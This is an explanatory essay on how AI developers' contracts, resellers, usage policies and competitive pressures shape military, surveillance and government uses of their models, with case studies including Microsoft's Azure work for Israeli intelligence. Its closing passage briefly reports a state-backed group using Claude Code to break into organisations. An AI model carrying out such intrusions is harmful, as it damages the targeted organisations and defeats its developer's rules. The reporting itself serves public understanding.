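# AI developers' commercial deals and the limits on how customers use AI

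## What AI developers sell, through whom it reaches users, and who sets the rules

AI developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta train large general-purpose models, which researchers call foundation models. These models write text and software, analyse documents and images, and carry out long tasks with little supervision. Developers earn money by selling access to them. Customers include individuals with monthly subscriptions, banks, hospitals, police forces and armies. Many of these customers never deal with the developer because they buy from a cloud company or from a software firm that has built the developer's model into its own product.

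Most large developers also publish a usage policy, which sets out what customers may not do with the models. Some rules, such as the ban on child sexual abuse material, are uncontroversial. Others concern weapons, surveillance or political campaigning, which some customers do lawfully and will pay to use AI for. This raises the questions of whether developers' commercial deals lead to harmful uses and whether the wish for revenue weakens the rules developers set. The answers depend on the details of contracts, because a usage policy binds only the people who have agreed to it, and a developer can act only on breaches it can detect.

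### The kinds of deal

Direct sale is the simplest arrangement. A person subscribes to an app such as ChatGPT or Claude, or a company buys access through an application programming interface (API), which lets the company's own software send requests to the model. The developer signs the contract, receives the requests and can close the account. But a company with API access may run an app with a million users of its own, whom the developer does not know.

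Cloud companies resell models alongside their computing services. The *Anthropic Transparency Report*, which Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models compiled in 2025 with comments from Anthropic, lists four ways to reach Claude Opus 4: Anthropic's own app, its API, Amazon's Bedrock service and Google's Vertex AI. Customers who use Bedrock or Vertex AI have an account with Amazon or Google, and Anthropic has written separate commercial terms for each service.

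Integrators are a step further removed from the developer. The best-known is Palantir, which sells data-analysis software to governments and large companies. In November 2024, it announced with Anthropic and Amazon that it would offer Claude to American intelligence and defence agencies.

Governments also buy directly from developers, sometimes on terms that differ from the public policy, as the Pentagon has done. For some government customers, Anthropic's policy allows the company to "tailor use restrictions to that customer's public mission and legal authorities" if it judges the remaining restrictions and safeguards adequate.

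In an infrastructure deal with a state, the government, or a company close to it, supplies land, power or capital for data centres, and the developer brings its models and its demand for computing. One example is OpenAI's Stargate project in the United Arab Emirates, announced in May 2025. A usage policy does little to constrain such a deal because it governs what people ask of a model, not who owns the data centre where the model runs. The host government may also gain some leverage over the developer, whose operations come to depend on equipment under that government's jurisdiction.

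Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek have released the weights of some models for anyone to download under a licence. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained network, and a user who runs them on a private machine doesn't send anything to the developer.

The table gives the usual position. Negotiated contracts depart from it, and developers seldom publish those.

| Deal | Who holds the contract with the user | Whose usage policy applies | Who can see the requests | Who can cut off access |
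|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct subscription or API | The developer; for an app that runs on the API, the app's maker | The developer's, plus any terms of the app's maker | The developer and the app's maker | Either of them |
| Cloud resale | The cloud company | The developer's and the cloud company's | The cloud company; the developer only as far as their agreement provides | The cloud company; the developer by withdrawing the model |
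| Integrator | The integrator | The developer's, as far as each contract passes it down, plus the integrator's | The integrator and the company that hosts the model | The integrator; the host or developer, usually only for the integrator as a whole |
| Government agreement | The developer or a reseller | The developer's, as the contract amends it | Depends on where the model runs; on a closed network, chiefly the agency | The developer if it runs the model; otherwise whoever the contract names |
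| Infrastructure deal with a state | The developer and its partners, with the state or a state-backed company | The developer's for people who use the model; separate terms for the site | Whoever operates the model's servers | The developer, the operator or the host state |
| Released weights | Nobody, apart from the licence | The licence's restrictions, if it has any | Whoever runs the copy | Nobody, once the user has the files |

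### One request, from the user to the model

Suppose a police department has a contract with an integrator, and an analyst there uses the integrator's software to ask which people on a list visited a certain address last month. The software adds its own instructions and some records from the department's database, then sends everything to a cloud company under the integrator's account. The cloud company runs the model on its servers, may filter the text, and returns an answer, which the software displays. The AI developer trained the model, wrote the usage policy and takes a share of the fee.

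The developer may never see this request, because the text may stay on the cloud company's servers. If the text does reach the developer, it arrives under the name of the integrator, which may serve both police departments and insurers. The text also doesn't show whether the department had a warrant, whether an officer checked the answer, or whether the answer led to an arrest, so a lawful search and an abusive one can look the same to the developer.

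The little that developers disclose fits this account. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), which scores developers annually on how much they reveal about their business, reports that IBM and Writer, which sell mainly to other businesses, lack information from the companies that deploy their models about how much those companies use them and for what. Anthropic declined to answer similar questions, without saying it lacked the information. It told Stanford CRFM that it could not name its five largest enterprise customers and that it was "not able to share" the usage of products built on Claude. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026), a page of enforcement figures, describes automated detection of child sexual abuse material on "first-party services", meaning those the company runs itself. The page does not describe detection on Bedrock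 or Vertex AI, so it is unclear who looks for such material there.

Anthropic's rules apply more widely. According to ConductAtlas, a third-party summary of companies' terms, the policy in effect since September 2025 also covers people who get access through authorised resellers and "passthrough access". On that reading, the rules cover the police analyst, but it is largely up to the integrator and the cloud company to enforce them.

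Cloud companies are awkwardly placed to enforce developers' policies. Klyman (2024) compared these policies line by line in *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* and noted that Amazon's cloud distributed models from seven developers, including Amazon itself. Anthropic's policy matched each of the other six on fewer than 60% of the categories he tracked. Amazon would therefore have had to enforce a different policy for each model or apply the strictest rule on every point to all of them. Klyman found little evidence that resellers had built the tools to do either.

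### How a usage policy binds

Many developers call their usage policy an acceptable use policy, which Klyman defines as a developer's policy on how people can and cannot use a foundation model. Developers make the policy binding by writing it into their terms of service or, for released weights, into a copyright licence. Under the terms, the developer can punish a breach, for instance by limiting a user's requests or banning the account.

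A usage policy differs from a model card and a model behaviour policy. A model card describes a model and its intended uses, but it is not an enforceable contract. A model behaviour policy sets out what the model should and should not do, and developers implement it through training and filters. These rules can differ from the usage policy, so a model may refuse a request that the usage policy allows or comply with one that it forbids.

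Courts require little for a company's online terms to count as a contract, according to *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024), and many AI companies have begun to meet that low bar. Even in a valid contract, some terms may be unenforceable. According to the article, courts will probably reject anti-competitive provisions and many restraints on copying, but they are likely to uphold some narrow "responsible use" terms.

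Usage policies also protect the developers who write them. Klyman points out that Meta's Llama licences make users responsible for any claims that arise from their use of the model. He expects such terms to have much more influence on companies, whose lawyers dislike risk, than on private individuals.

Use restrictions have the weakest legal footing when developers release a model's weights. It is unclear whether copyright covers weights, and if it doesn't, a copyright licence gives the developer nothing to enforce. Licence terms also vary. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) compares five families of models. Breach of Meta's Llama 4 licence leads to termination, and DeepSeek's licence restricts military use. Alibaba releases its Qwen models under Apache 2.0, a standard licence with no use restrictions. It has a separate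 usage policy, but the model cards don't mention it, so people who download Qwen could easily miss it. In *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use*, McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues (2025) analysed the licences of 1.7 million models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them. They found that use restrictions were spreading and argued that the field urgently needs tools to track whether anyone follows them.

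### What the policies forbid, and what developers disclose

Klyman's survey is the fullest early record of what developers prohibited. He collected the policies of 30 developers, 19 of them American, as they stood in April 2024, and found 127 distinct prohibited uses. Anthropic listed 69 of these, OpenAI and Cohere 46 each, and the Technology Innovation Institute in the United Arab Emirates six. Developers that released their model weights listed an average of 24.5, compared with 20 for those that did not. One of his explanations is that developers give up little by prohibiting a use when they cannot enforce the prohibition.

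All 30 policies banned illegal content. Explicit bans on misinformation and harassment appeared in 26 policies each, and on harm to children in 21. Only seven policies mentioned weapons, and seven mentioned surveillance. A ban on all illegal content already covers child abuse material, so the lack of an explicit clause on harm to children matters less than it seems. But much work on weapons and surveillance is legal, and a general ban on illegal content doesn't restrict that work.

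Developers said far less about enforcement than about which uses they prohibited. Klyman, in a post also titled *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models*, used the 2023 transparency index, which covered ten leading developers. All ten published their prohibited uses, but only three disclosed how they enforced these rules, and only two gave users any justification when they enforced them.

Later work has repeated both halves of this exercise. *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* (Davidson, Burnat and colleagues, 2026) compared the content of Anthropic's, OpenAI's, Google's, DeepSeek's and xAI's terms as of November 2025. All five companies banned illegal activity. Only Anthropic and OpenAI had terms on developing weapons, or substantial terms on surveillance and criminal justice; Google had a single clause about tracking people without consent. The comparison probably favours Anthropic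 and OpenAI somewhat, because its categories came from their policies. Still, it suggests that after two years of growth, developers had no common rule on the uses that governments and defence companies are most likely to want.

Wan and colleagues scored 13 companies' disclosures in 2025 against 100 indicators. More than half of the indicators were new, so the totals are not directly comparable with those from earlier years. On average, companies earned 69% of the points for usage policies. Every company earned the two points for stating who may use its model and for what, but together they earned only about half of the remaining points, which covered how they enforce the policy, how often, and whether it varies by region. Meta earned none of these remaining points. Companies could earn an enforcement point even by stating that they did not enforce the policy.

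In 2024, OpenAI described a system of human reviewers and automated classifiers that led to warnings, suspensions and bans. It disclosed less for its o3 model in 2025. Wan and colleagues found little more than a remark that the model can decline to call the image generator.

Companies also scored poorly on the questions most directly related to commercial deals. One group of indicators covered information such as each developer's five largest enterprise customers and five largest government contracts. Companies averaged 29% on that group; OpenAI scored 14%, and Amazon and xAI scored zero.

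Some companies now publish enforcement counts. Anthropic banned 690,000 accounts in the first half of 2025, 1.45 million in the second half and 11.4 million in the first half of 2026, according to the August 2025, January 2026 and July 2026 editions of its *System Trust and Reporting*. The August 2025 edition mentions only usage policy violations as grounds for a ban, while the later two also include violations of the terms of service and the rules on supported regions. Anthropic does not break down the totals, so the increase could reflect more misuse, better detection, more users or a crackdown on accounts in unsupported regions. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page counts 126,597 child-safety reports for the same half-year. Outsiders cannot learn anything about a particular government contract or integrator from either company's figures.

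### Three complaints about AI deals

Critics of AI companies' deals often run together three complaints that call for different evidence.

Prohibited misuse is a harmful use that breaks the developer's terms. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes misuse that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including cyber operations, influence campaigns, fraud and surveillance. Developers and their critics agree that these uses are wrong, but they may disagree about whether the developer looked hard enough for them. Developers have a financial incentive to check less, because checks cost money and turn some customers away.

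Permitted harmful use is use that critics consider harmful but the terms allow, so better detection of violations doesn't prevent it. A use may be permitted because the terms don't mention it, as when a developer has no surveillance clause, or because a private contract is looser than the public policy. Klyman observed that a weapons manufacturer could negotiate such a contract while regulators and the public still assumed the published rules applied. People who defend sales to police forces and armies would dispute the word "harmful", and many of them believe that elected governments, not vendors, should decide which lawful uses are acceptable.

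The remaining complaint is that developers change their rules to win business. In January 2024 OpenAI deleted a line from its policy that had prohibited "military and warfare" uses, and Klyman cites reports that it did so to make partnerships with militaries easier. An army planner who used GPT-4 to schedule supply convoys would have broken that rule in December 2023 but not in February 2024, though the convoys would have been equally harmful. OpenAI's motive is hard to establish, since such a broad ban also covers work that few people object to, such as translation or medical logistics.

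Commercial pressure can also act without changing the wording of a developer's rules. OpenAI's terms state that its services are not for diagnosing or treating any health condition, and Anthropic's classify healthcare as a high-risk use that requires human review. Davidson and colleagues note that both companies launched health products in January 2026. Anthropic's product is compatible with its rule as long as hospitals and insurers have a person review the output, but these customers are much better placed than Anthropic to know whether that happens.

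## How revenue and competition affect what developers permit

A developer that turns away a customer loses the fee, and the use it objected to may go ahead anyway if a competitor accepts the customer. Researchers described this problem years before AI developers had much to sell to militaries. Their work is mostly about the race to build AI, so it needs some adaptation to apply to the choice of customers, but it describes fairly precisely when competition weakens developers' restraint.

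### The racing argument

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c and chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the highest score wins. The winner succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e is "enmity". At e = 0 a team doesn't care which team succeeds, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

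Suppose capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and some maximum µ, and none of the n teams knows any team's capability, including its own. A team that lowers its safety level s by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ, and winning rather than losing is worth s × e to it. But it also runs an extra risk of ε if it would have won anyway, which has probability 1/n. The gain and the loss balance at s = µ/(en), or at full safety if that exceeds 1. This is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no team can do better by changing only its own choice.

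With µ and e both at 1, two teams settle on a safety level (s) of 0.5, which means a 50% chance of disaster, and five teams settle on 0.2, which means an 80% chance. If enmity (e) falls by half, two teams take full precautions. Less intuitively, when two teams at full enmity know each other's capabilities, the risk of disaster rises from 50% to about 67%, because the leader takes only as much precaution as its lead allows.

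When developers compete for customers, a strict usage policy is roughly like s, the level of safety precautions in the race model, because it reduces sales. The pressure on developers ought to be weaker than in the model, since a developer that loses one contract can bid for the next, whereas a team that loses the race has lost for good. But the winning team in the model suffers from any disaster it causes. A developer that sells a surveillance tool is not subject to the surveillance, so it has less reason to hold back than the teams in the model do.

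In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who all worked at OpenAI at the time, include lost revenue among the costs of responsible development. For example, a company may forgo revenue by declining to build a lucrative facial recognition system that may undermine civil liberties. If every company would prefer a more careful industry, but each expects to gain by being less careful than the others, they face a collective action problem.

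Drug companies also gain from reaching the market early, and Askell and colleagues ask why they don't race to the bottom on safety. They think the most plausible explanation is that regulation, lawsuits and customers' reactions penalize established industries for their failures. Those protections are weaker for harmful uses of AI that developers permit. People who buy medicine want it to be safe because they take it themselves, but a police force or an army may prefer a model with fewer restrictions, and the people harmed, such as a wrongly identified suspect, have no part in the sale. Economists call harms to people outside a sale negative externalities, and Askell and colleagues expect companies to under-invest in preventing them.

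They acknowledge that the argument assumes being first is worth a good deal, while in many markets latecomers do better. It also treats companies as if they cared only about profit. The three do not believe this, and they warn that treating companies this way can be self-fulfilling. They think companies are more likely to cooperate when they trust one another, have much to gain together, and would not lose much by showing restraint alone. When a company considers refusing a contract, the loss it would bear by refusing alone is often the obstacle to cooperation.

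### A refused contract in numbers

In a hypothetical case, a government offers a developer $200 million for a use that the developer considers harmful. Let h be the harm in dollars, and let q be the probability that a rival would serve the customer and do equal harm if the developer refused. Refusing then prevents an expected harm of only (1 − q)h, while the developer loses the full $200 million.

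With q = 0.9, refusal prevents a tenth of the harm. A developer that weighed harm to strangers as heavily as its own losses would refuse if h came to more than $2 billion. If it were the only possible supplier, it would refuse at anything above $200 million. (Strictly, the developer loses the profit and not the fee. If $80 million of the fee were profit, the two thresholds would be $800 million and $80 million.)

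Rivals need not be especially unscrupulous for q to be this high. If three rivals each have a 54% chance of accepting, independently of one another, the chance that at least one accepts is about 90%. If one of them commits to refusing, q falls to about 79%, and the first developer's refusal prevents roughly twice as much harm. Joint restraint therefore prevents much more harm than restraint by one company, although antitrust law limits what competitors may agree to. A large buyer can weaken that restraint by making the same demand of every supplier. In January 2026, for example, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that the Pentagon's AI contracts include an any-lawful-use clause within 180 days.

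OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, evidently thinks that if one developer refuses the government's terms, another will almost certainly accept them. In March 2026, days after OpenAI reached its own deal with the Pentagon, he told employees that at least one other company, which he assumed would be Elon Musk's xAI, would in effect tell the government "We'll do whatever you want". The procurement scholar Tillipman (2026), in *Military AI Policy by Contract*, reads the remark as a sign of the competitive pressure on OpenAI's own safeguards. Because Altman was making a prediction about a competitor just after OpenAI had taken the work, his remark is weak evidence of what xAI would do, but better evidence of how a developer reasons when it decides what to accept. Altman also hoped that having the best models would persuade the government to work with OpenAI "even if our safety stack annoys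 them". In Armstrong and colleagues' model, too, a team with a clear lead can take more precautions.

The example assumed that the rival would do equal harm. If the rival's model were less capable and did only 60% as much harm, refusal would prevent 46% of the harm (1 − 0.9 × 0.6), and the threshold would fall from $2 billion to about $435 million. Refusal would also prevent more harm if the rival were delayed. A rival that needed a year to prepare for a two-year contract could do at most half the harm, so refusal would prevent at least 55%. Such delays are realistic. Tillipman cites a *Washington Post* report that military commanders depended so heavily on Claude that the administration would use government powers to keep it until a replacement was available.

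But a worse model can also do more harm, for instance by picking out the wrong people. If the rival's product did 20% more harm than the refusing developer's, refusal would on average increase the harm by 8%. Developers that sell to armies can make this argument in good faith, and it is strongest when the buyer is certain to buy something and the main danger is error. It is much weaker when the purpose itself is harmful, such as tracking dissidents, because a more accurate tool then does more harm.

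The example also treats q as fixed, but a refusal may change it. Other developers may find it easier to refuse once one has done so, and their staff may press them to. If one refusal lowered q to 0.6 for the next contract of the same kind, a second developer's refusal would prevent 40% of the harm instead of 10%. A refusal can also raise q. If the government punishes the company that refuses, its competitors see that they could be punished too and become less likely to refuse.

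The more basic problem is that "someone else will do it" can excuse anything. As q approaches 1, the harm that a refusal prevents approaches zero, however large h is. Ten suppliers could each reason correctly that their own refusal would make no difference, and the harm would happen only because all ten reasoned that way. Most people also think a company bears some responsibility for what it does, whatever others would have done, just as they wouldn't excuse a hired killer because another was available. In addition, whoever estimates q usually stands to be paid. A developer can still use the arithmetic to estimate how much good a refusal would do, but it doesn't settle whether the developer may take part.

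### Four changes of policy

Between January 2024 and February 2025, four leading American developers relaxed public restrictions on military or intelligence work. Each gave reasons, and each had current or prospective government business.

OpenAI moved first, when it deleted its ban on "military and warfare" uses in January 2024. The new text kept a rule against using the service to harm people or to develop or use weapons. A spokesman first told The Intercept, for *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for “Military and Warfare”* (2024), that the company wanted universal principles that were easy to remember and apply. He later added that OpenAI wanted to pursue some national security work that fitted its mission, such as cybersecurity tools with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, and that the change gave it "the ability to have these discussions".

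The later explanation is more informative than the timing because it connects the change to a particular project. It doesn't establish that OpenAI wanted the money, since a company might well take on defensive cybersecurity work for other reasons. Two of the critics The Intercept interviewed pointed to Microsoft, a major defence contractor that had invested $13 billion in OpenAI and resold its software. Heidy Khlaaf, a specialist in the safety of autonomous systems, objected that the change replaced a rule about safety with one about compliance with the law, which permits a good deal of warfare.

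Anthropic took a different route in mid-2024, when it kept its general policy and wrote exceptions to it into contracts. The same announcement said that two Claude 3 models were now on sale to American intelligence agencies through Amazon, and that selected agencies could use them for legally authorised foreign intelligence analysis. Its examples included combating human trafficking and warning early of military activity so that diplomats could try to prevent it. The bans on weapons design, censorship, disinformation and malicious hacking stayed. A later version of the terms, *Exceptions to our Usage Policy*, also lists domestic surveillance among the uses that remain banned. Anthropic said it made the exceptions because government users have particular needs, missions and legal powers. The exceptions were explicitly linked to sales, because Anthropic wrote them for the customers it was announcing.

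Meta followed in November 2024, when it opened its Llama models to American defence agencies and their contractors. Mobile World Live noted that the models' licence prohibited use for military purposes, warfare, the nuclear industry and espionage. The partners included Lockheed Martin, Palantir and Anduril, a maker of autonomous weapons. In *Open Source AI Can Help America Lead in AI*, Clegg (2024), Meta's president of global affairs, wrote that the company wanted to support the security of America and its allies, and that American models should become the world's open standard before Chinese ones did. His examples ranged from summarising aircraft maintenance documents to uses closer to combat, such as planning operations and finding adversaries' vulnerabilities.

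Of the four companies, Meta is the one whose case revenue explains least well, because it gives Llama away and collected no licence fee from the agencies that used it. A company can still profit from a free product that becomes the standard, and Clegg said that the spread of American models served both economic and security interests. With that statement, Meta came closer than the other three companies to naming a commercial motive.

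On February 4, 2025, Google dropped commitments it had made in 2018. According to DatacenterDynamics, it had promised not to pursue weapons whose main purpose was to injure people, or surveillance that violated "internationally acceptable norms". The replacement text, which SiliconANGLE (2025) quotes, calls for "appropriate human oversight" and respect for widely accepted principles of international law and human rights. Two senior executives, James Manyika and Demis Hassabis, explained the revision in Google's *Responsible AI* by citing a global competition for AI leadership and arguing that democracies should lead. They didn't mention removing the weapons and surveillance pledges.

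Google published its old pledges in response to employee protests against its part in a Pentagon project to help weapons systems identify targets, and it gave up the project (Fortune, 2025). The 2025 post also lists what the company will weigh in considering new engagements, including whether the work needs custom research or relies on "general purpose, widely-available technology". That criterion makes a version of the replacement argument part of company policy, since a customer can more easily get widely available technology from someone else.

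Four relaxations in thirteen months fit the argument that competition drives a race to the bottom, but timing alone can't show that money was the cause. Large developers sign deals so often that almost any policy change will fall near one. SiliconANGLE noted that Google's post appeared shortly before its annual results, but any post in early February would have. Two other developments could have influenced all the companies at once. Their models had become useful for intelligence work, and the US government had come to see AI as a contest with China. Both developments raised the military's demand and may also have changed executives' minds about whether it was right to meet it. A ban as broad as OpenAI's old one also prohibited harmless work, so a company could have reason to narrow it even without a buyer.

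Better evidence of whether sales drove these changes would come from inside the companies, such as drafts that discuss a particular bid or a record of who asked for the change. It would also be telling if companies loosened rules only for uses that had a buyer and kept banning equally harmless uses that had none. So far, the public record supports only the narrower conclusion that all four companies changed their rules in ways that made sales to governments easier, and that OpenAI and Anthropic themselves tied the changes to work they wanted to do.

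### The case for arming democracies

Defenders of these changes argue that authoritarian states will use AI in their armed forces whatever American companies do, so a developer that abstains weakens only the democracies. J.D. Russell, an investor in Anthropic, said in *Anthropic's investors could be the key to ending its Pentagon standoff* (Mathews, 2026) that he respected the company's limits, but that America's adversaries were pursuing the same capabilities "with far fewer constraints". Many defenders add that elected governments, unlike a vendor's policy team, answer to courts and voters.

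There is some reason to think that developers' stated motives are sincere. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* that democracies must be able to set the terms on which powerful AI arrives, partly so that authoritarian states cannot overpower them. When Anthropic decides whether to relax a rule for an agency, it likewise considers how much independent and democratic oversight the agency is under. A company that only wanted revenue would have little reason to apply that test. In early 2026, Anthropic also refused uses that a customer requested while its model continued to support military operations, a combination that neither pacifism nor a desire for revenue alone explains well.

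The argument that democracies should lead doesn't settle whether a given use by a democratic government is acceptable. Domestic surveillance is dangerous because it can damage the oversight that the argument relies on. The argument is also convenient for the companies that make it, because it would justify nearly any sale to the US government.

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams cut their precautions when enmity is high, meaning that they think a rival's victory would be very bad. A developer that thinks a Chinese lead in AI would be a catastrophe has high enmity in this sense. The model therefore suggests that a developer can sincerely believe that democracies must win and, because of that belief, accept risks it would otherwise refuse. To judge whether it has done so, outsiders need to know which safeguards it kept when the customer objected to them.

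### Investors

Training leading models costs far more than most developers earn, so they depend on whoever can supply that much capital. In July 2025 *Wired* obtained a message in which Amodei told Anthropic's staff that the company would seek money from the Gulf states. *Anthropic Opens Door to Gulf Investment* (Kurko, 2025) quotes much of the message. Amodei estimated that the Middle East had "easily $100B or more" to invest and wrote that staying at the frontier would be substantially harder without that capital. A year earlier Anthropic had turned down Saudi money on national security grounds.

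In the memo, Amodei wanted "purely financial" investments that gave investors no leverage, but he thought the prospect of money in future rounds could still give them "some soft power" and make their other requests harder to resist. He worried that Anthropic might not get the largest sums without agreeing to some of those requests. Amodei had decided that Anthropic would no longer hold out while other companies gained an advantage by going "deeper and deeper in bed with the Middle East". He wrote that because the industry had not kept to a common position, Anthropic was "stuck with it as an individual company". This is the collective action problem that Askell and colleagues described.

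Qatar's sovereign wealth fund joined Anthropic's $13 billion funding round in September 2025, its $30 billion round in February 2026 and a later $65 billion round, according to Zawya. MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company, co-led the February round. It already backed OpenAI and xAI, according to EnterpriseAM, so it now had stakes in three rivals. An investor with stakes in all three has little reason to want one to undercut the others, but it can put its next investment into whichever is most accommodating.

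In *Anthropic Says We Must Stop Authoritarian AI*, Biddle (2026) accuses the company of a double standard. In May 2026 Anthropic published a policy paper arguing that democracies must lead in AI and describing how China uses the technology for repression. The paper didn't mention that Abu Dhabi, an authoritarian monarchy, owned part of Anthropic. The criticism of Anthropic's consistency is fair, but it is a charge of hypocrisy rather than influence. Biddle objects to the company's silence about its owners and does not accuse it of relaxing any rule for them. Anthropic's share structure also gives outside investors little formal control. Amodei worried about informal influence, which outsiders could easily miss because it would show up in requests the company never put in writing or in customers it chose not to offend.

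Mathews spoke to six Anthropic investors and found them divided over the company's dispute with the Pentagon. Jacques Tohme, of the firm Amerocap, said he "did not agree" with the company's position. Patrick Hable, of 3 Comma Capital, thought the refusal would turn out well for business and was right either way. Larger shareholders had more reason for caution. Amazon sells its own services to the Pentagon, and its chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly declined to take Anthropic's side when he met Hegseth. Two venture investors, Lightspeed and Iconiq, contacted others to look for a way out of the dispute.

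Anthropic did not give way. Some investors later complained that Amodei would not listen even to experienced technology executives on matters as serious as the Pentagon conflict, according to a report by The Information that the Chinese news site Phoenix translated (凤凰网's *Anthropic创始人的“抽象”B面*, 2026). One investor called him more of a religious leader than a chief executive. These complaints suggest that investors had limited power over the decision. Anthropic was growing fast and could choose its investors, while a developer short of cash might have found it harder to ignore them.

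### Advertising

Advertisers could affect what a model tells its users. In January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would test advertisements in ChatGPT for American users on its free and cheapest paid plans. It promised to label the advertisements, keep them separate from the answers and not let them influence what ChatGPT says.

If OpenAI keeps that promise, a hotel chain can't pay for a favourable answer about its hotels. Subtler effects are harder to rule out. A business that depends on advertising earns more when people stay longer and has reason to avoid subjects that make sponsors nervous. OpenAI has said that it doesn't optimise for time spent in ChatGPT, but both assurances are the company's own account of its system. A single answer that recommends a sponsor's product would prove little, because the product may be good. A fair test would ask the same questions many times from accounts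 with and without advertisements, before and after a sponsor signed up, and compare the answers.

### What a refusal can earn

Anthropic's experience in early 2026 suggests that a refusal can bring in business as well as lose it. Mathews reports that Claude became the most downloaded app in both Apple's and Android's app stores in the days after the Pentagon announced a deal with OpenAI in Anthropic's place. Anthropic said it had more new users on the following Monday than on any previous day. Tillipman attributes Claude's rise in Apple's store partly to a boycott of OpenAI by its users.

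Mathews values the contract at about $200 million, or roughly 1% of Anthropic's annual revenue. According to Tillipman, that was the maximum over two years, so Anthropic lost at most $100 million a year. About 417,000 new subscribers at $20 a month would bring in as much. But most people who download an app never pay for it, and this kind of enthusiasm can fade within weeks, so the downloads don't prove that Anthropic gained more revenue than it lost. The government's retaliation also put far more revenue at risk than the contract was worth. Still, the episode is evidence against the simplest version of the racing argument, in which customers never reward restraint.

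The dispute doesn't show why Anthropic refused, either. Biddle calls it a "killer marketing advantage", and Amodei reportedly wrote in a memo to staff that the public saw the company "as the heroes". But a company can benefit from a refusal, as from a sale, without having made the decision for that reason. When Anthropic refused, it could hardly have known that the public would take its side.

The backlash also changed what OpenAI agreed to. OpenAI took the work within hours, as the replacement argument predicts. Then, after users left and hundreds of OpenAI and Google employees signed a letter supporting Anthropic's position, OpenAI announced an amendment under which its system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance" of Americans. Tillipman finds gaps in that wording and credits the amendment to public pressure rather than formal legal review. If the amendment restrains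 the Pentagon at all, OpenAI's contract does less harm than it would have otherwise, and Anthropic's refusal achieved more than (1 − q)h.

All of this depended on publicity. Askell and colleagues note that buyers can reward safety only when they can find out about it, and in this case the government itself had announced the dispute. Most contracts are confidential, and a developer that privately turns down an integrator's request loses the fee without gaining any downloads.

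## What customers have done with AI they were sold

Outsiders mostly learn how customers use AI when a developer publishes an investigation or when somebody talks to a journalist. Developers' reports tend to cover private accounts, whose requests the developer can read. The known cases involving armies and intelligence agencies came out through the press.

In some of these cases, the customer broke the supplier's terms or is accused of doing so. In others, chiefly the use of Claude in American military operations, the supplier says the customer broke no rule. In either case, the customer may have needed the product to do the harm, may have used it to do the harm more cheaply, or might have done the same without it. In most of the cases below, AI seems to have made the work cheaper or faster, though the evidence for this is weaker than the evidence for what happened.

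### Microsoft and the Israeli military

On August 6, 2025, The Guardian reported that Unit 8200, part of Israel's military intelligence, was keeping recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. The newspaper had worked with two local outlets, +972 Magazine and Local Call. According to Amnesty International, the journalists described a system that collected, stored, replayed and analysed millions of civilians' calls from Gaza and the West Bank.

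Microsoft had already reviewed its work for the Israeli military once, after employees and members of the public raised concerns. In May 2025, Microsoft (2025) announced that it had found no evidence that Israel's defence ministry had broken its terms or used its technology to harm people in Gaza. The reviewers had interviewed dozens of employees and read internal documents. The review did not cover what customers did on their own servers or what the ministry did on other companies' clouds, which Microsoft acknowledged it could not see.

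After the article appeared, Microsoft hired the law firm Covington & Burling for a second review. On September 25 its president, Brad Smith, told staff that the company had disabled some cloud storage and AI services for a unit of the ministry. In *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, Smith wrote that the evidence supported "elements" of the newspaper's account, including the ministry's use of Azure storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. Microsoft has not named the unit or confirmed that the storage held civilians' calls.

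Microsoft could not have confirmed the second point, because it never opened the customer's files. It relied on financial statements, internal documents and messages. A storage bill shows how much data a customer keeps, but not whose voices are in it. The company promises not to supply technology for the mass surveillance of civilians and not to read customers' content in this kind of investigation. Both promises are reasonable, but keeping the privacy promise makes the surveillance promise very hard to check. Smith thanked The Guardian because some of its sources had information that Microsoft could not access.

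Microsoft's withdrawal probably did little to limit the surveillance. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre quotes a later Guardian report that Unit 8200 appeared to have moved the data out of the Netherlands within days of the first article, whereas Microsoft disabled the services 50 days after it. Intelligence sources told the newspaper that the unit planned to use Amazon's cloud instead. Neither Amazon nor the Israeli military answered the newspaper's questions. If those sources were right, the Azure contract made the system cheaper or quicker to build, but Israel could have run it elsewhere. Losing the AI services may have hurt the unit more than losing the storage, but Microsoft has not disclosed which services they were.

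Microsoft closed the matter in June 2026. Its *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up* reported that Covington's factual findings had not changed and that Microsoft had given the ministry a chance to show that its use complied with the terms. Microsoft still sells the ministry software, cloud computing and AI services, including translation. It promised a new channel for employees' concerns and better checks before it signs national security contracts.

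The Decoder, a technology news site, pointed out that the published account omits staff departures at Microsoft's Israeli subsidiary. In May 2026, the digital rights group EFF had joined Amnesty and others in asking Microsoft to publish the investigation's findings and suspend business tied to serious abuses. Publishing the findings would help most with what remains uncertain about the case, because outsiders have only Microsoft's summary of the evidence, not the records behind it.

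### A hacking campaign run largely by Claude

Anthropic could see its customer much more clearly in the case it made public in November 2025. It reported that a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state had used its programming tool, Claude Code, to try to break into about thirty organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. A small number of the intrusions succeeded. Anthropic had noticed the activity in mid-September.

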